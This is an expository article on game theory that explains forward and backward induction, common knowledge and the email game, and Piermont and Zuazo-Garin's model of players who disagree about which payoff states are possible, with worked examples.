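# Forward and backward induction when players almost agree on which payoffs are possible

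## Games with uncertain payoffs and what common knowledge adds

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a dynamic game, the players move over time and see at least some of each other's moves, so they can learn from what an opponent has done. For example, a seller who turns down a generous offer reveals something about the lowest price she would accept, and how much the buyer learns depends on which reasons he considers possible. Forward induction and backward induction are two rules for interpreting a surprising move. A player using forward induction looks for a sensible reason behind the move, while one using backward induction may treat it as a mistake and still expect sensible play afterward.

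Most work on both rules assumes that the players agree completely on which payoffs are possible, that each knows the others agree, and so on. In *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021) relaxed this assumption very slightly and found that forward-induction predictions can then widen abruptly, while backward-induction predictions do not. The Journal of Economic Theory has since asked for a revision, which Piermont's *Curriculum Vitae* lists as "Misspecified Information in Dynamic Games".

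### A game in three moves

A game tree is a diagram of every way a game can unfold. It starts at one point, branches wherever a player has a choice, and ends at a set of points called outcomes. A history is the list of moves up to some point in the tree.

The running example below comes from Piermont and Zuazo-Garin. Player 1 first either stops (D1) or advances (A1). If player 1 advances, player 2 either stops (d) or advances (a). If player 2 also advances, player 1 ends the game by choosing D2 or A2. Both players see every move.

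| Moves | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | x | 0 |
| A1, d | 0 | 0 |
| A1, a, D2 | 2 | −1 |
| A1, a, A2 | 1 | 1 |

The payoffs measure how much each player values an outcome, and a player facing a gamble cares about the average payoff. In the benchmark version, x equals 2.

A strategy names a move for every history at which the player might have to choose, including histories that the strategy itself prevents. Player 1 has four strategies, because she can combine either opening move with either closing move, and player 2 has two. If player 1 stops at once, the outcome is the same whether she planned to play D2 or A2 later. Some writers therefore treat those two plans as one strategy, but the difference between them matters below.

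Piermont and Zuazo-Garin assume throughout that the rules of the game are common knowledge, because anyone can describe objectively who moves when and what material result follows. But how much a player values a result is personal, and they see no reason why all players should agree even on which payoffs are possible.

### Payoff states, beliefs and best choices

A payoff state specifies what every outcome is worth to every player. In the three-move game, a state consists of eight numbers, and changing x from 2 to 2.1 produces a different state. The state space is the set of payoff states that a player considers possible at any point in the game.

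Players may know different things about the state. Suppose x is either 2 or 3 and only player 1 knows which. The value of x is then player 1's payoff type, the part of the payoff state that she knows privately from the start. Player 2 has only one payoff type, because she has no private information. In general, a payoff state is a combination θ = (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the players' payoff types and θ₀ covers whatever neither player knows. A player never doubts her own payoff type, whatever happens in the game.

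A player has beliefs about whatever she doesn't know. Player 2 might put probability 0.7 on x = 2, which is a first-order belief. Player 1 knows x but may be unsure how likely player 2 thinks each value is, so she has a second-order belief, which is a belief about player 2's beliefs. Player 2 has a third-order belief about that belief, and so on. Each player's infinite sequence of such beliefs is her belief hierarchy. It describes what she believes before the first move, and later moves can overturn it.

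A conjecture consists of one belief about payoffs and opponents' strategies at the start of the game, and another for each history at which the player may have to move. The player updates by conditional probability whenever her earlier belief gave the new history positive probability. Suppose player 2 initially gives probability 0.8 to D1, 0.05 to "A1, then D2" and 0.15 to "A1, then A2". When she sees A1, she rules out D1 and rescales the other probabilities to 0.25 for D2 and 0.75 for A2. If she had started out certain of D1, rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero, and the probability calculus would put no limit on what she may believe after seeing A1. Forward and backward induction restrict these beliefs in different ways.

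A strategy is sequentially rational, or a sequential best response, if it is a best choice at every history the strategy can reach, given the belief the player holds there. In symbols, write U(μ, s | θᵢ, h) for the average payoff that player i, with payoff type θᵢ and conjecture μ, expects from strategy s once the game has arrived at history h. Then s is a sequential best response when

U(μ, s | θᵢ, h) ≥ U(μ, s′ | θᵢ, h) for every alternative s′ and every history h of player i that s can reach.

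If, after A1, player 2 assigns probability q to D2, her expected payoff is −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q from advancing and 0 from stopping, so advancing is a best choice exactly when q is at most one half. With the numbers above, q is 0.25 and advancing has an expected payoff of 0.5. If player 2 had begun the game certain of D1, she would have expected 0 from either plan, so both would be optimal judged only by her initial belief. Sequential rationality is stricter because it requires her choice after A1 to be best under the belief she holds at that point.

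The phrase "can reach" matters too. No sequentially rational player 1 with these payoffs follows "A1, then A2", because at her last move D2 gives her 2 and A2 only 1. The plan "D1, then A2" can be sequentially rational if D1 is a best first move, because the plan never reaches that last move.

### Common knowledge and its near misses

Unlike belief, knowledge cannot be false. Formal treatments usually turn a theory of knowledge into a theory of belief by dropping this requirement. The distinction matters here because players in Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's setting can be wrong about which payoffs are possible. Economists often say "common knowledge" where "common belief" would be more exact, and the philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the term "common knowledge", later called it unfortunate for this reason.

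A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late but thinking that no one else does. Once a student says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

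The extra orders of knowledge can change what people do. Suppose two diners at a picnic both have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone with a messy face has wiped it. Both diners already knew that at least one face was messy, but the announcement still changes what they do. Neither wipes her face at the first ring, and both do at the second. Each reasons that if her own face were clean, the other diner would have seen that, concluded that she herself was the messy one, and wiped her face at the first ring. Without the announcement, neither could have reasoned this way, because neither knew that the other knew at least one face was messy.

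*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022) gives a small model in which one can count the orders of knowledge. There are six possible states of the world, numbered 1 to 6. Ann (the names are added here) cannot tell 1, 2 and 3 apart, nor 4 from 5. Bob cannot tell 1 from 2, nor 3 from 4. A person knows a fact in a given state if the fact holds in every state she cannot distinguish from it. Suppose the true state is 5, and consider the fact "the number is at least 3". Ann knows the state is 4 or 5 and Bob knows it is 5, so both know the fact. Each also knows that both know it. But Ann does not know that Bob knows that she knows it, because the state could be 4 as far as she can tell. In state 4, Bob could not rule out state 3, where Ann would not know the fact. The fact is common knowledge only in state 6, which both can identify.

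State 5 is a small example of the kind of "almost common" knowledge most relevant here, in which agreement holds up to some finite order and fails beyond it. With more states, the failure can first occur at order one hundred or one million. Even a failure that remote may affect behaviour.

### The email game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that it can. Two people, here called Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. In the A-state, which has probability 0.51, each gets 2 if both choose A. In the B-state, which has probability 0.49, each gets 2 if both choose B. A is the safe choice because, in either state, a person who chooses B while the other chooses A gets −4. All other payoffs are 0.

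Only Lizzi learns the state. If it is the B-state, her computer sends a message to Joanna's, which automatically confirms receipt. Lizzi's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with a small probability ε, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each woman sees only how many messages her own computer sent. Every message that arrives adds an order of knowledge about the B-state. If ε is 1/1000, the exchange lasts a thousand messages on average.

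If the B-state were common knowledge, both choosing B would be an equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by switching alone, and each would get 2. The argument that they nevertheless choose A goes as follows for ε = 0.1, using the payoffs and probabilities in Vanderschraaf and Sillari's *Rubinstein's Proof* (2022).

Suppose Lizzi chooses A in the A-state, where A never does worse than B. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either the A-state holds (weight 0.51) or the B-state holds and Lizzi's message was lost (weight 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). Joanna therefore gives the A-state a probability of about 0.91. Choosing A earns her at least 1.82 on average and choosing B at most −3.47, so she chooses A.

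Suppose Lizzi is in the B-state and her computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message was lost, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and Joanna's reply was lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lizzi thus gives probability 0.53 to the case in which Joanna has heard nothing and, as just shown, chooses A. Choosing B earns Lizzi at most −4 × 0.53 + 2 × 0.47, or roughly −1.2, against 0 for A, so she chooses A even though she knows that the B-state holds. The same calculation applies to Joanna after one message, to Lizzi after two, and so on indefinitely. Whoever is waiting for a reply finds it slightly more likely that her own last message was lost than that the reply was. More reliable email does not change this, because if each message is lost with probability ε, the probability that her own message was the one lost is 1/(2 − ε), which exceeds one half for every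 positive ε.

Lizzi and Joanna may never have been close to common knowledge. Liang points out that the information itself changes abruptly when ε reaches zero. With perfect email, only two situations can arise: silence in the A-state and an endless exchange in the B-state. With any positive ε, there are infinitely many situations in between. Closeness to common knowledge can instead be measured by common p-belief, under which everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p, everyone gives at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on through all orders. Liang contrasts this common "almost-knowledge" with "almost-common" knowledge. In the email game, the B-state is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however small ε is, because of the same roughly even uncertainty about the last message. By this measure, the players were always far from common knowledge. The result does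 not depend on the unusual protocol, since *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, extends it to more realistic timing of messages and to more than two players. The example shows that closeness order by order, however many orders one checks, does not guarantee similar behaviour.

### What makes a prediction robust

An analyst who writes down a model of a game never observes anyone's full belief hierarchy, so it is worth asking which of her predictions would survive a small error in it. The usual test goes by the name of upper hemicontinuity. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, states it for a rule W that assigns to each player's type t, meaning her payoff type together with her belief hierarchy, a set W(t) of strategies she might follow. A sequence of types t₁, t₂, … approaches t if the payoff type is eventually the same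 and, at each fixed order, the beliefs converge to those of t. The rule is robust if

whenever tₘ → t and s ∈ W(tₘ) for every m, then also s ∈ W(t).

The condition requires that anything the rule predicts in models arbitrarily close to the benchmark, it also predicts in the benchmark. Suppose a person chooses between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble worth 1 + 1/m on average. She gambles for every m, so a robust rule has to allow the gamble at the limit, where the two are worth the same. A rule that broke the tie in favour of the sure payoff would fail. A robust rule can allow both choices at the limit, because the condition only forbids predictions from disappearing at the benchmark, and new ones may appear there.

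In the email game, Lizzi's beliefs approach common knowledge of the B-state, in Wang's sense, as the number of messages grows, yet she chooses A however many messages are sent. A is also an equilibrium choice when the B-state is common knowledge, since a person who expects the other to choose A loses 4 by choosing B. A rule that lists every equilibrium therefore still includes her choice, and the example is a problem only for a more ambitious rule that selects "both choose B" as the sensible result. The jump that Piermont and Zuazo-Garin found for forward induction goes the other way, because nearby models allow outcomes that the benchmark excludes. Upper hemicontinuity rules out that kind of jump.

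Lizzi and Joanna also move only once, and in a one-move game it makes no difference whether a payoff state has probability zero for a player or is missing from her state space. In a dynamic game it can matter, because a surprising move may lead her to believe in a state to which she initially gave probability zero. Suppose player 2 in the three-move game is initially certain that x = 2 but regards x = 1 as possible. If A1 surprises her, she can switch to believing that x = 1, in which case player 1 gave up less by advancing. If x = 1 is not in her state space, she cannot explain the move that way, even though her belief hierarchy before the first move may be the same in both cases. A model of a dynamic game can therefore be slightly wrong about initial beliefs or about which states the players regard as possible, and a rule that is robust to one kind of error need not be robust to the other.

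## Two ways to interpret an unexpected move

Conditional probability doesn't limit what player 2 may believe after an unexpected A1 in the three-move game, so a theory of play has to specify which beliefs are reasonable. Strong rationalizability and backward rationalizability, the formal versions of forward and backward induction used here, restrict beliefs differently. Both are elimination procedures that start with all strategies and, in each round, delete every strategy that is not a best response to any admissible conjecture. They differ mainly in which conjectures are admissible.

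### Strong rationalizability

Pearce introduced this procedure in 1984 under the name extensive-form rationalizability, and Battigalli analysed and clarified it in the 1990s. Battigalli, Beneduci and Tebaldi (2018) explain in *Interactive Epistemology in Simple Dynamic Games with a Continuum of Strategies* that Battigalli chose the newer name to distinguish the procedure from weaker notions of rationalizability for dynamic games.

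If the opponent's surviving strategies could have led to the current history, a player must believe that the opponent is following one of them. If they could not, she believes that the opponent is following a strategy that survived the most recent round whose survivors could have led there. She therefore credits her opponent with the highest level of rationality that fits the moves so far. Schipper and Zhou (2024) call this the best-rationalizability principle in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*.

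To write this down, let t again stand for a player's type (her payoff type together with her belief hierarchy), and let F₀(t) contain all her strategies. For k = 1, 2, …, a strategy s belongs to Fₖ(t) if there is a conjecture μ that agrees with t's initial beliefs and satisfies two conditions:

- s is a sequential best response to μ;
- for every m < k and every history h, if some opponent type t′ has a strategy s′ in Fₘ(t′) that can reach h, then μ(h) gives probability 1 to pairs (t′, s′) of this kind.

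The strongly rationalizable strategies of t are those in Fₖ(t) for every k. In finite games, t always has at least one. *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (2023) reports that Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proved this in 2013, even for players who are unaware of some possibilities.

The beliefs concern pairs because a move may make sense for one payoff type and not for another. A player who explains her opponent's move can therefore learn about his payoffs as well as his plans. The second condition applies only to histories that some surviving strategy can reach. At a history that no rational strategy reaches, a player may believe anything, which matters once players disagree about which payoffs are possible.

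In the three-move game with x = 2, payoffs are common knowledge and each player has a single type, so only strategies matter. Suppose player 1 initially thinks that player 2 will advance with probability p. Stopping at once pays her 2, and "A1, then D2" pays 2p on average. Advancing is therefore a best choice only if p = 1, when it ties with stopping, but a tie is enough for "A1, then D2" to survive round 1. Both plans that begin with D1 also survive, while "A1, then A2" is eliminated because it is never sequentially rational. Player 2 keeps both of her strategies, since in round 1 she may believe anything about what player 1 will do.

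In round 2, if player 2 sees A1, she has to explain it. The only surviving strategy that leads there is "A1, then D2", so she must be certain that player 1 will play D2. Advancing would give her −1 and stopping gives her 0, so only d survives. In round 3, player 1 is certain that player 2 will play d. Advancing would give player 1 0 instead of 2, so both of her remaining plans begin with D1, and D1 is the only predicted outcome.

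By round 4, none of player 1's surviving strategies includes A1. But the requirements from earlier rounds still apply, and "A1, then D2" survived rounds 1 and 2, so player 2 still expects D2 after seeing A1. She believes that an opponent who played A1 is rational and believes player 2 is rational too, but has misjudged how player 2 reasons. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin describe a player 1 who advances because she thinks player 2 doesn't expect player 1 to be rational at her last move, and will therefore advance as well.

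### Rationality as a working hypothesis

The elimination rounds are a method of calculation, and it is fair to ask what players would have to think for their behaviour to match it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, answered with a notion they call strong belief. A player strongly believes a claim E if she is certain of it at the start and at every later history that does not contradict it:

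μ(h)(E) = 1 for every history h that is consistent with E.

A player who strongly believes a claim treats it as her "working hypothesis". E₁ is the claim that every player is rational, meaning that each follows a sequential best response to her own beliefs, whatever those are. E₂ adds that every player strongly believes the others are rational, E₃ adds that every player strongly believes the others satisfy E₂, and so on. Rationality and common strong belief in rationality means that all these claims hold. Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that the strategies players can then choose are exactly the strongly rationalizable ones. Battigalli and colleagues showed that m orders of strong belief in rationality correspond to m + 1 rounds of elimination, and extended the result from finite games to some infinite ones, including infinitely repeated games.

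Someone who is certain of a claim is also certain of any weaker claim it implies. But strong belief in a claim does not imply strong belief in a weaker one, as Battigalli and Catonini (2025) point out in *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward-Induction Reasoning*. Suppose player 2 strongly believes that player 1 is rational and expects the reply d. A1 contradicts this claim, because a rational player who expects d would have stopped. Once player 2 sees A1, her strong belief in the claim no longer restricts what she expects, and she might even expect A2. She goes on expecting D2 only if she also strongly believes the weaker claim that player 1 is rational, which A1 does not contradict. This is why the formal definition covers every m < k, and not just the latest round.

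Battigalli and Siniscalchi's result also assumes that the model contains every hierarchy of conditional beliefs a player could hold. In *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012) studied the same assumptions about reasoning across all models, including those that leave some beliefs out, and obtained a different solution concept. In the three-move game, for example, suppose everyone takes it for granted that player 1 always gives the reply d at least some small probability. Then p is below 1, and A1 is never a best choice. Player 2 has no rational explanation for A1, so she may expect A2 and advance. Player 1 still stops at once, but player 2's reply is no longer determined. So what a player can infer from a move depends on which explanations she considers available, even if nobody has changed her mind about the payoffs.

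### Backward rationalizability

Penta (2011, 2015) developed backward rationalizability, and *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* (Catonini and Penta, 2024) gives a general account of it. The concept restricts only a player's beliefs about the future. Whatever has happened, she expects her opponents to continue in a way that has survived elimination so far. That continuation may belong to a strategy that would never have led to the current history, in which case she supposes that the opponent deviated from it earlier.

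Let B₀(t) contain all strategies of type t. For k = 1, 2, …, a strategy s belongs to Bₖ(t) if there is a conjecture μ that agrees with t's initial beliefs and satisfies two conditions:

- s is a best choice, given μ, at every history where the player may move, including those that s itself prevents;
- for every history h, if μ(h) gives positive probability to a pair (t′, s′), then some strategy in Bₖ₋₁(t′) makes the same choices as s′ from h onward.

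Catonini and Penta note that one change to the second condition produces forward induction. If a player must believe, wherever possible, in complete surviving strategies that lead to h, and not just in their continuations, the procedure becomes strong rationalizability. Under the unchanged condition, she can also draw any conclusion, or none, about an opponent's payoff type from a surprising move.

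In the three-move game, round 1 removes both plans that end with A2, since D2 pays player 1 more at the last move. In round 2, player 2 expects D2 after A1, whatever she thinks of A1 itself, and chooses d. In round 3, player 1 stops at once. The two procedures leave these strategies:

| After round | Strong: player 1 | Strong: player 2 | Backward: player 1 | Backward: player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
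| 1 | D1 then D2; D1 then A2; A1 then D2 | a; d | D1 then D2; A1 then D2 | a; d |
| 2 | D1 then D2; D1 then A2; A1 then D2 | d | D1 then D2; A1 then D2 | d |
| 3 | D1 then D2; D1 then A2 | d | D1 then D2 | d |

The plan "D1, then A2" doesn't affect the forward-induction calculation, because player 2 can't explain seeing A1 by a plan that begins with D1. Under backward rationalizability, she could suppose that player 1 meant to follow that plan, advanced by mistake and will now play A2. If the plan survived round 1, player 2 could therefore advance, and D1 would no longer be the only prediction. Catonini and Penta remove the plan by requiring best choices at every history. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's 2021 definition requires them only at histories the strategy can reach. Read literally, it would let the plan survive, but their solution of the game is D1 alone, so the stricter requirement should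 be used here.

Catonini and Penta also prove that working backward from the end of the game finds the backward-rationalizable behaviour. One treats each last decision point as a game of its own, deletes the strategies that are never best there, moves one step back and repeats. This gives the textbook backward-induction solution if payoffs are common knowledge, every player sees every move and there are no relevant ties. A relevant tie occurs when a player is indifferent between two outcomes that her own choice separates. The three-move game has one at x = 2, because player 1 gets 2 both from D1 and from the path A1, a, D2. Working backward still gives a single answer there (D2, then d, then D1).

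In 2014, Perea gave the procedure a foundation called common belief in future rationality. At every history, each player believes that the others will choose rationally from then on, believes that they believe the same about their opponents, and so on. Battigalli and De Vito gave another foundation in 2021, which separates what a player plans from what she does. Even after a move that did not fit an optimal plan, players continue to believe that their opponents have made optimal plans and will carry them out from then on. Both foundations are for games whose payoffs are common knowledge.

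Catonini and Penta argue that backward induction allows players to interpret a surprising move as a mistake but doesn't require it, although economists often say that it treats such moves as mistakes. They give an example in which this difference affects play. Player 2 is certain that player 1 will stop, but player 1 continues. Both then choose at the same time, player 1 among n, c and s, and player 2 among w, m and e. Against n, c and s respectively, player 2 gets (3, 2, 0) from w, (2, 0, 2) from m and (0, 1, 3) from e. If continuing was a mistake, the reasonable choices for player 1 are n and c, and w gives player 2 more than m against both. If it was deliberate, they are c and s, and e gives her more than m against both. She has reason to choose m only if she thinks the move could have been either. For example, if she thinks n and s are equally likely, m gives her 2 on average, while w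 and e each give her 1.5. Backward rationalizability allows m, so it can't require her to be sure that the move was a mistake.

### Which belief gives way

Before the three-move game begins, player 2 may well believe both that player 1 chooses sensibly and that player 1 expects the reply d. After A1, she can't keep both beliefs and also assume that player 1 moved as planned. If she uses forward induction, she still believes that the move was deliberate and sensible, and gives up the belief that player 1 expected d. If she uses backward induction, she may still believe that player 1 expected d and regard A1 as a slip, but she must believe that player 1 will choose sensibly from now on. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin describe this as a difference in epistemic priority, meaning which beliefs a player is more willing to give up. When payoffs are uncertain, a player using forward induction may also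 have to revise her beliefs about her opponent's payoffs, as far as her state space allows.

Both ways of reasoning lead player 2 to d here, but their predictions differ in a game that Catonini and Penta take from Perea. Player 1 can stay out or enter. If she stays out, she gets 4 and player 2 gets 0. If she enters, player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column at the same time. Each cell shows player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

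| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 3 | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **M** | 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 6, 0 |

Backward reasoning starts with the choices after entry. R is never a good choice for player 2, because P gives her a higher payoff in every row. Without R, B is never a good choice for player 1, because T gives her a higher payoff in both remaining columns. The other choices all survive, because P is best against T, T is best against Q, Q is best against M, and M is best against P. Player 1 is therefore willing to enter and play T if she gives Q a probability of at least two thirds, since her expected payoff is then at least 4. Backward rationalizability allows player 1 either to stay out or to enter and play T, with player 2 choosing P or Q after entry.

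Under forward induction, player 2 considers that player 1 gave up 4 by entering. M yields at most 3, so no sensible player enters to play M. Player 2 concludes that player 1 plans to play T or B, and P is the best reply to both. Player 1 foresees this and stays out, because she could get at most 3 against P. Staying out is the only strongly rationalizable outcome. Under backward rationalizability, player 2 may still reply with Q, because she may think that player 1 entered by accident and will now play M.

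### Why forward induction narrows the outcomes

Forward induction reduced three possible outcomes to one in that game. When payoffs are common knowledge, backward rationalizability allows every outcome that strong rationalizability allows, so forward induction never adds outcomes. If players also see every move and there are no relevant ties, both allow only the backward-induction outcome. Reny obtained a similar result in 1992 for a related notion called explicability, which *Interactive beliefs, epistemic independence and strong rationalizability* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 1999) connects with a version of strong rationalizability. Battigalli proved the result for strong rationalizability in 1997, and Heifetz and Perea gave a more direct proof in 2015. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin credit Chen and Micali (2013), Perea (2018) and Catonini (2020) with results for games in which players do not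 see every move.

The same is not true of strategies. One example is a four-move game in which players 1 and 2 take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue.

| Who stops the game | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, at move 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2, at move 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1, at move 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Player 2, at move 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody | 4 | 2 |

Under backward induction, player 2 would stop at move 4, so player 1 would stop at move 3, so player 2 would stop at move 2, so player 1 stops at move 1. Under forward induction, if player 2 gets to move, she reasons that player 1 has given up 3 and can do better only if nobody stops. She infers that player 1 plans to continue at move 3, mistakenly hoping that player 2 will continue at move 4. Player 2's best plan is therefore to continue at move 2 and stop at move 4, which gives her 3. Player 1 stops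 at move 1 in either case, so the outcome is the same even though player 2's planned choice at move 2 is different.

Comparing the order in which the two procedures delete strategies helps explain why the outcomes still agree. A strategy is conditionally dominated if, at some history it can reach, another strategy, possibly a randomized one, pays more against every remaining opposing strategy that reaches that history. Shimoji and Watson showed in 1998 that deleting all such strategies in every round leaves the strongly rationalizable ones. In the four-move game, the first round deletes player 1's plan "continue, then stop", since it pays at most 2 and stopping at once pays 3. Player 2 can then explain a first move of "continue" only by the plan "continue, then continue".

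Working backward, we first delete "continue, then continue", as soon as it is clear that player 2 would stop at move 4, and keep "continue, then stop" for longer. Player 2 then expects player 1 to stop at move 3. Both orders of deletion eventually eliminate both plans. They leave player 2 with different strategies, but she never gets a chance to use them under any of player 1's remaining strategies. Chen and Micali proved in general that different orders of deleting conditionally dominated strategies always leave the same outcomes, though they can leave very different strategies.

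When players move at the same time, the backward procedure can end before all conditionally dominated strategies have been deleted. In the entry game, it lets player 2 expect M after entry, although no surviving plan of player 1 combines entry with M. If we continue deleting but consider only plans that enter, T is the only row left, so we delete Q and then entry. This leaves the strongly rationalizable outcome, as Chen and Micali's theorem implies. Extra rounds of deletion can remove outcomes but never add any, so the forward-induction outcomes lie within the backward-induction ones. The backward procedure sometimes also deletes choices at histories that no remaining strategy reaches, where conditional dominance doesn't apply, but those deletions cannot affect the outcome.

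### The conjecture for uncertain payoffs

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin conjectured, but did not try to prove, that forward induction also narrows the outcomes when payoffs are uncertain, as long as the state space is common knowledge. In all their examples where this relation fails, players disagree about the state space. Catonini and Penta, whose framework allows for uncertain payoffs, state that strong rationalizability refines backward rationalizability. But they cite Perea (2018) and Catonini (2020) for this, which Piermont and Zuazo-Garin list among the results for commonly known payoffs.

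Battigalli and Catonini have done the work closest to this question. In one of their examples, a sender whose payoff type is x, y or z sends the message "left" or "right". The receiver sees the message but not the type. She answers "left" with L1 or L2 and "right" with R1, R2 or R3. Each cell shows the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| Sender's type | L1 | L2 | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
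| x | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| y | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| z | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Suppose first that the receiver may start with any belief about the type. Type x never sends "right", which gives it a payoff of zero. A receiver who sees "right" therefore rules out x, and with it the reply R3. Type y then cannot gain from "right" either. The receiver now concludes that "right" came from z and answers R1, so z also prefers "left". All types send "left", and the receiver answers L1 or L2.

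Suppose it is common knowledge that the receiver is initially certain of type z. This makes "right" a bad choice for z before it becomes one for y. A receiver surprised by "right" then attributes it to y and answers R2 instead of R1. Without the assumption about initial beliefs, forward induction excluded this strategy, but it already allowed the resulting outcome, "left" followed by L1. Battigalli and Catonini prove that, in general, restrictions only on initial beliefs about types may change the forward-induction strategies in unexpected ways but never add outcomes. Catonini (2020) had proved a similar result in *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning* for restrictions that amount to believing in a particular distribution over the game's outcomes.

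The conjecture holds in this example. Under backward rationalizability, the receiver may interpret "right" as a mistake by type x and respond with R3, so y may send "right" hoping to get 3. Backward rationalizability allows all the forward-induction outcomes, with or without the restriction to z. But Battigalli and Catonini's theorem compares forward-induction outcomes under different initial beliefs, not forward induction with backward induction.

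When initial beliefs are unrestricted, the results for commonly known payoffs may be enough. One could treat the payoff state as the hidden first move of an extra player who is indifferent between all outcomes, so that the payoffs of the enlarged game are common knowledge. Even if this works in detail, it does not prove the conjecture, because Piermont and Zuazo-Garin fix each player's initial belief hierarchy, which also narrows the backward-induction predictions. In the example, a receiver who is certain of z no longer answers L2 under backward rationalizability. A forward-induction outcome for one belief hierarchy could therefore be a backward-induction outcome only for other hierarchies. Neither a proof nor a counterexample for the conjecture in this form seems to have appeared.

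## How disagreement about possible payoffs is modelled

The conjecture that forward induction narrows the outcomes concerns games whose state space is common knowledge. A model without that assumption has to describe which payoff states each player considers possible, which ones she thinks the others consider possible, and so on. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin model these views separately from ordinary beliefs, because a surprising move can change a player's beliefs but not these views.

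They illustrate the difference with a naval battle. In 1597, the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin met over 120 Japanese warships with 13 of his own in the Myeongnyang Strait, where the current changes direction every three hours. The Japanese knew that Yi was an exceptional commander and familiar with the strait. They could have asked why he was willing to fight at such a disadvantage, but a reversal of the current did not occur to them. They attacked with the current behind them. When it turned, their ships collided, and Yi's fleet sank 30. Because a reversal was missing from their state space, Yi's decision to fight could not lead the Japanese to believe that the current would turn.

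### State spaces, level by level

In a game with two players, a subjective payoff structure for player 1 is a list that begins with

1. the state space player 1 considers,
2. the state space she thinks player 2 considers,
3. the state space she thinks player 2 thinks player 1 considers,

and continues without end. Without its first entry, the list is itself a subjective payoff structure, the one that player 1 attributes to player 2. With more players, the list branches. Player 1 may think that players 2 and 3 consider different state spaces, or that player 2 is wrong about what player 3 considers.

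Suppose that in the three-move game player 1 considers both x = 2 and x = 3 possible, but thinks that player 2 considers only x = 2 possible and believes this is common knowledge. Player 1's list is then {2, 3}, {2}, {2}, and so on. Each entry also specifies the players' payoff types, so it matters whether player 1 knows from the start which value is correct.

Every entry is a single state space, not a probability distribution over several. Player 1 can therefore be wrong about what player 2 considers possible, but not unsure about it. Any uncertainty she has must be represented in her belief hierarchy.

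The hierarchy has to fit the list, so a player's first-order belief can give positive probability only to states in her own state space. Her second-order belief can attribute to her opponent only beliefs about states that she thinks the opponent considers, and the same holds at higher orders. In the example, player 1 may know that x = 3, but she must be certain that player 2 is certain that x = 2.

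A player's payoff type, belief hierarchy and subjective payoff structure together form her subjective model. This model is standard if she thinks that one state space is common knowledge, so that all entries in her list agree. A model of the whole game is standard only if all players have standard subjective models with the same state space. Suppose player 1 takes it for granted that everyone knows x = 2, and player 2 takes it for granted that everyone knows x = 3. Each has a standard subjective model and suspects no disagreement, but the two models together don't form a standard model of the game.

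### What a surprise can change

A player's conjecture may change from one history to the next, but her beliefs about payoffs always stay within her own state space. Her beliefs about an opponent's type also stay within the set of types that fit the subjective payoff structure she attributes to that opponent. After a surprising move, she can change her mind about which state holds, what her opponent believes and what he plans to do, but she cannot add a state to her own state space or to the one she attributes to him.

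Player 2 in the earlier example is initially certain that x = 2 but can switch to x = 1 after A1. Suppose she thinks that player 1 thinks she considers only x = 2. Even after she switches, she will still think that player 1 thinks she cannot switch.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin treat the state space as a persistent belief rather than an objective fact. Since John Harsanyi's work of 1967–68, economists have routinely allowed players to hold different beliefs about payoffs. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's innovation is to let players also differ in what they could ever come to believe. They see this as continuing the "Wilson doctrine", named after an economist who wrote in 1987 that game theory would progress by gradually assuming less common knowledge. In their framework, only the rules of the game and the fact that players attach some utility to each outcome remain common knowledge.

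### Two players who disagree about x

The leading example changes only x, player 1's payoff from stopping at once. Player 2 takes it to be common knowledge that x = 2 + 1/n. Player 1 considers only x = 2 − 1/n possible, and she knows what player 2 thinks. With n = 10, player 2 considers only x = 2.1 possible and player 1 considers only x = 1.9 possible.

| Level | Player 1's list | Player 2's list |
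|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1.9 | x = 2.1 |
| 2 | x = 2.1 | x = 2.1 |
| 3 and above | x = 2.1 | x = 2.1 |

Since each state space contains a single state, it leaves only one possible belief hierarchy. Player 2 is certain that x = 2.1, certain that player 1 is certain of it, and so on. Player 1 is certain that x = 1.9 and that player 2 has the hierarchy just described. (The version of the paper dated 17 May 2021 gives player 1's belief as 2 + 1/n at one point, but this is a misprint, since that value is not in her state space. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin have the correct value in a copy dated one day earlier.)

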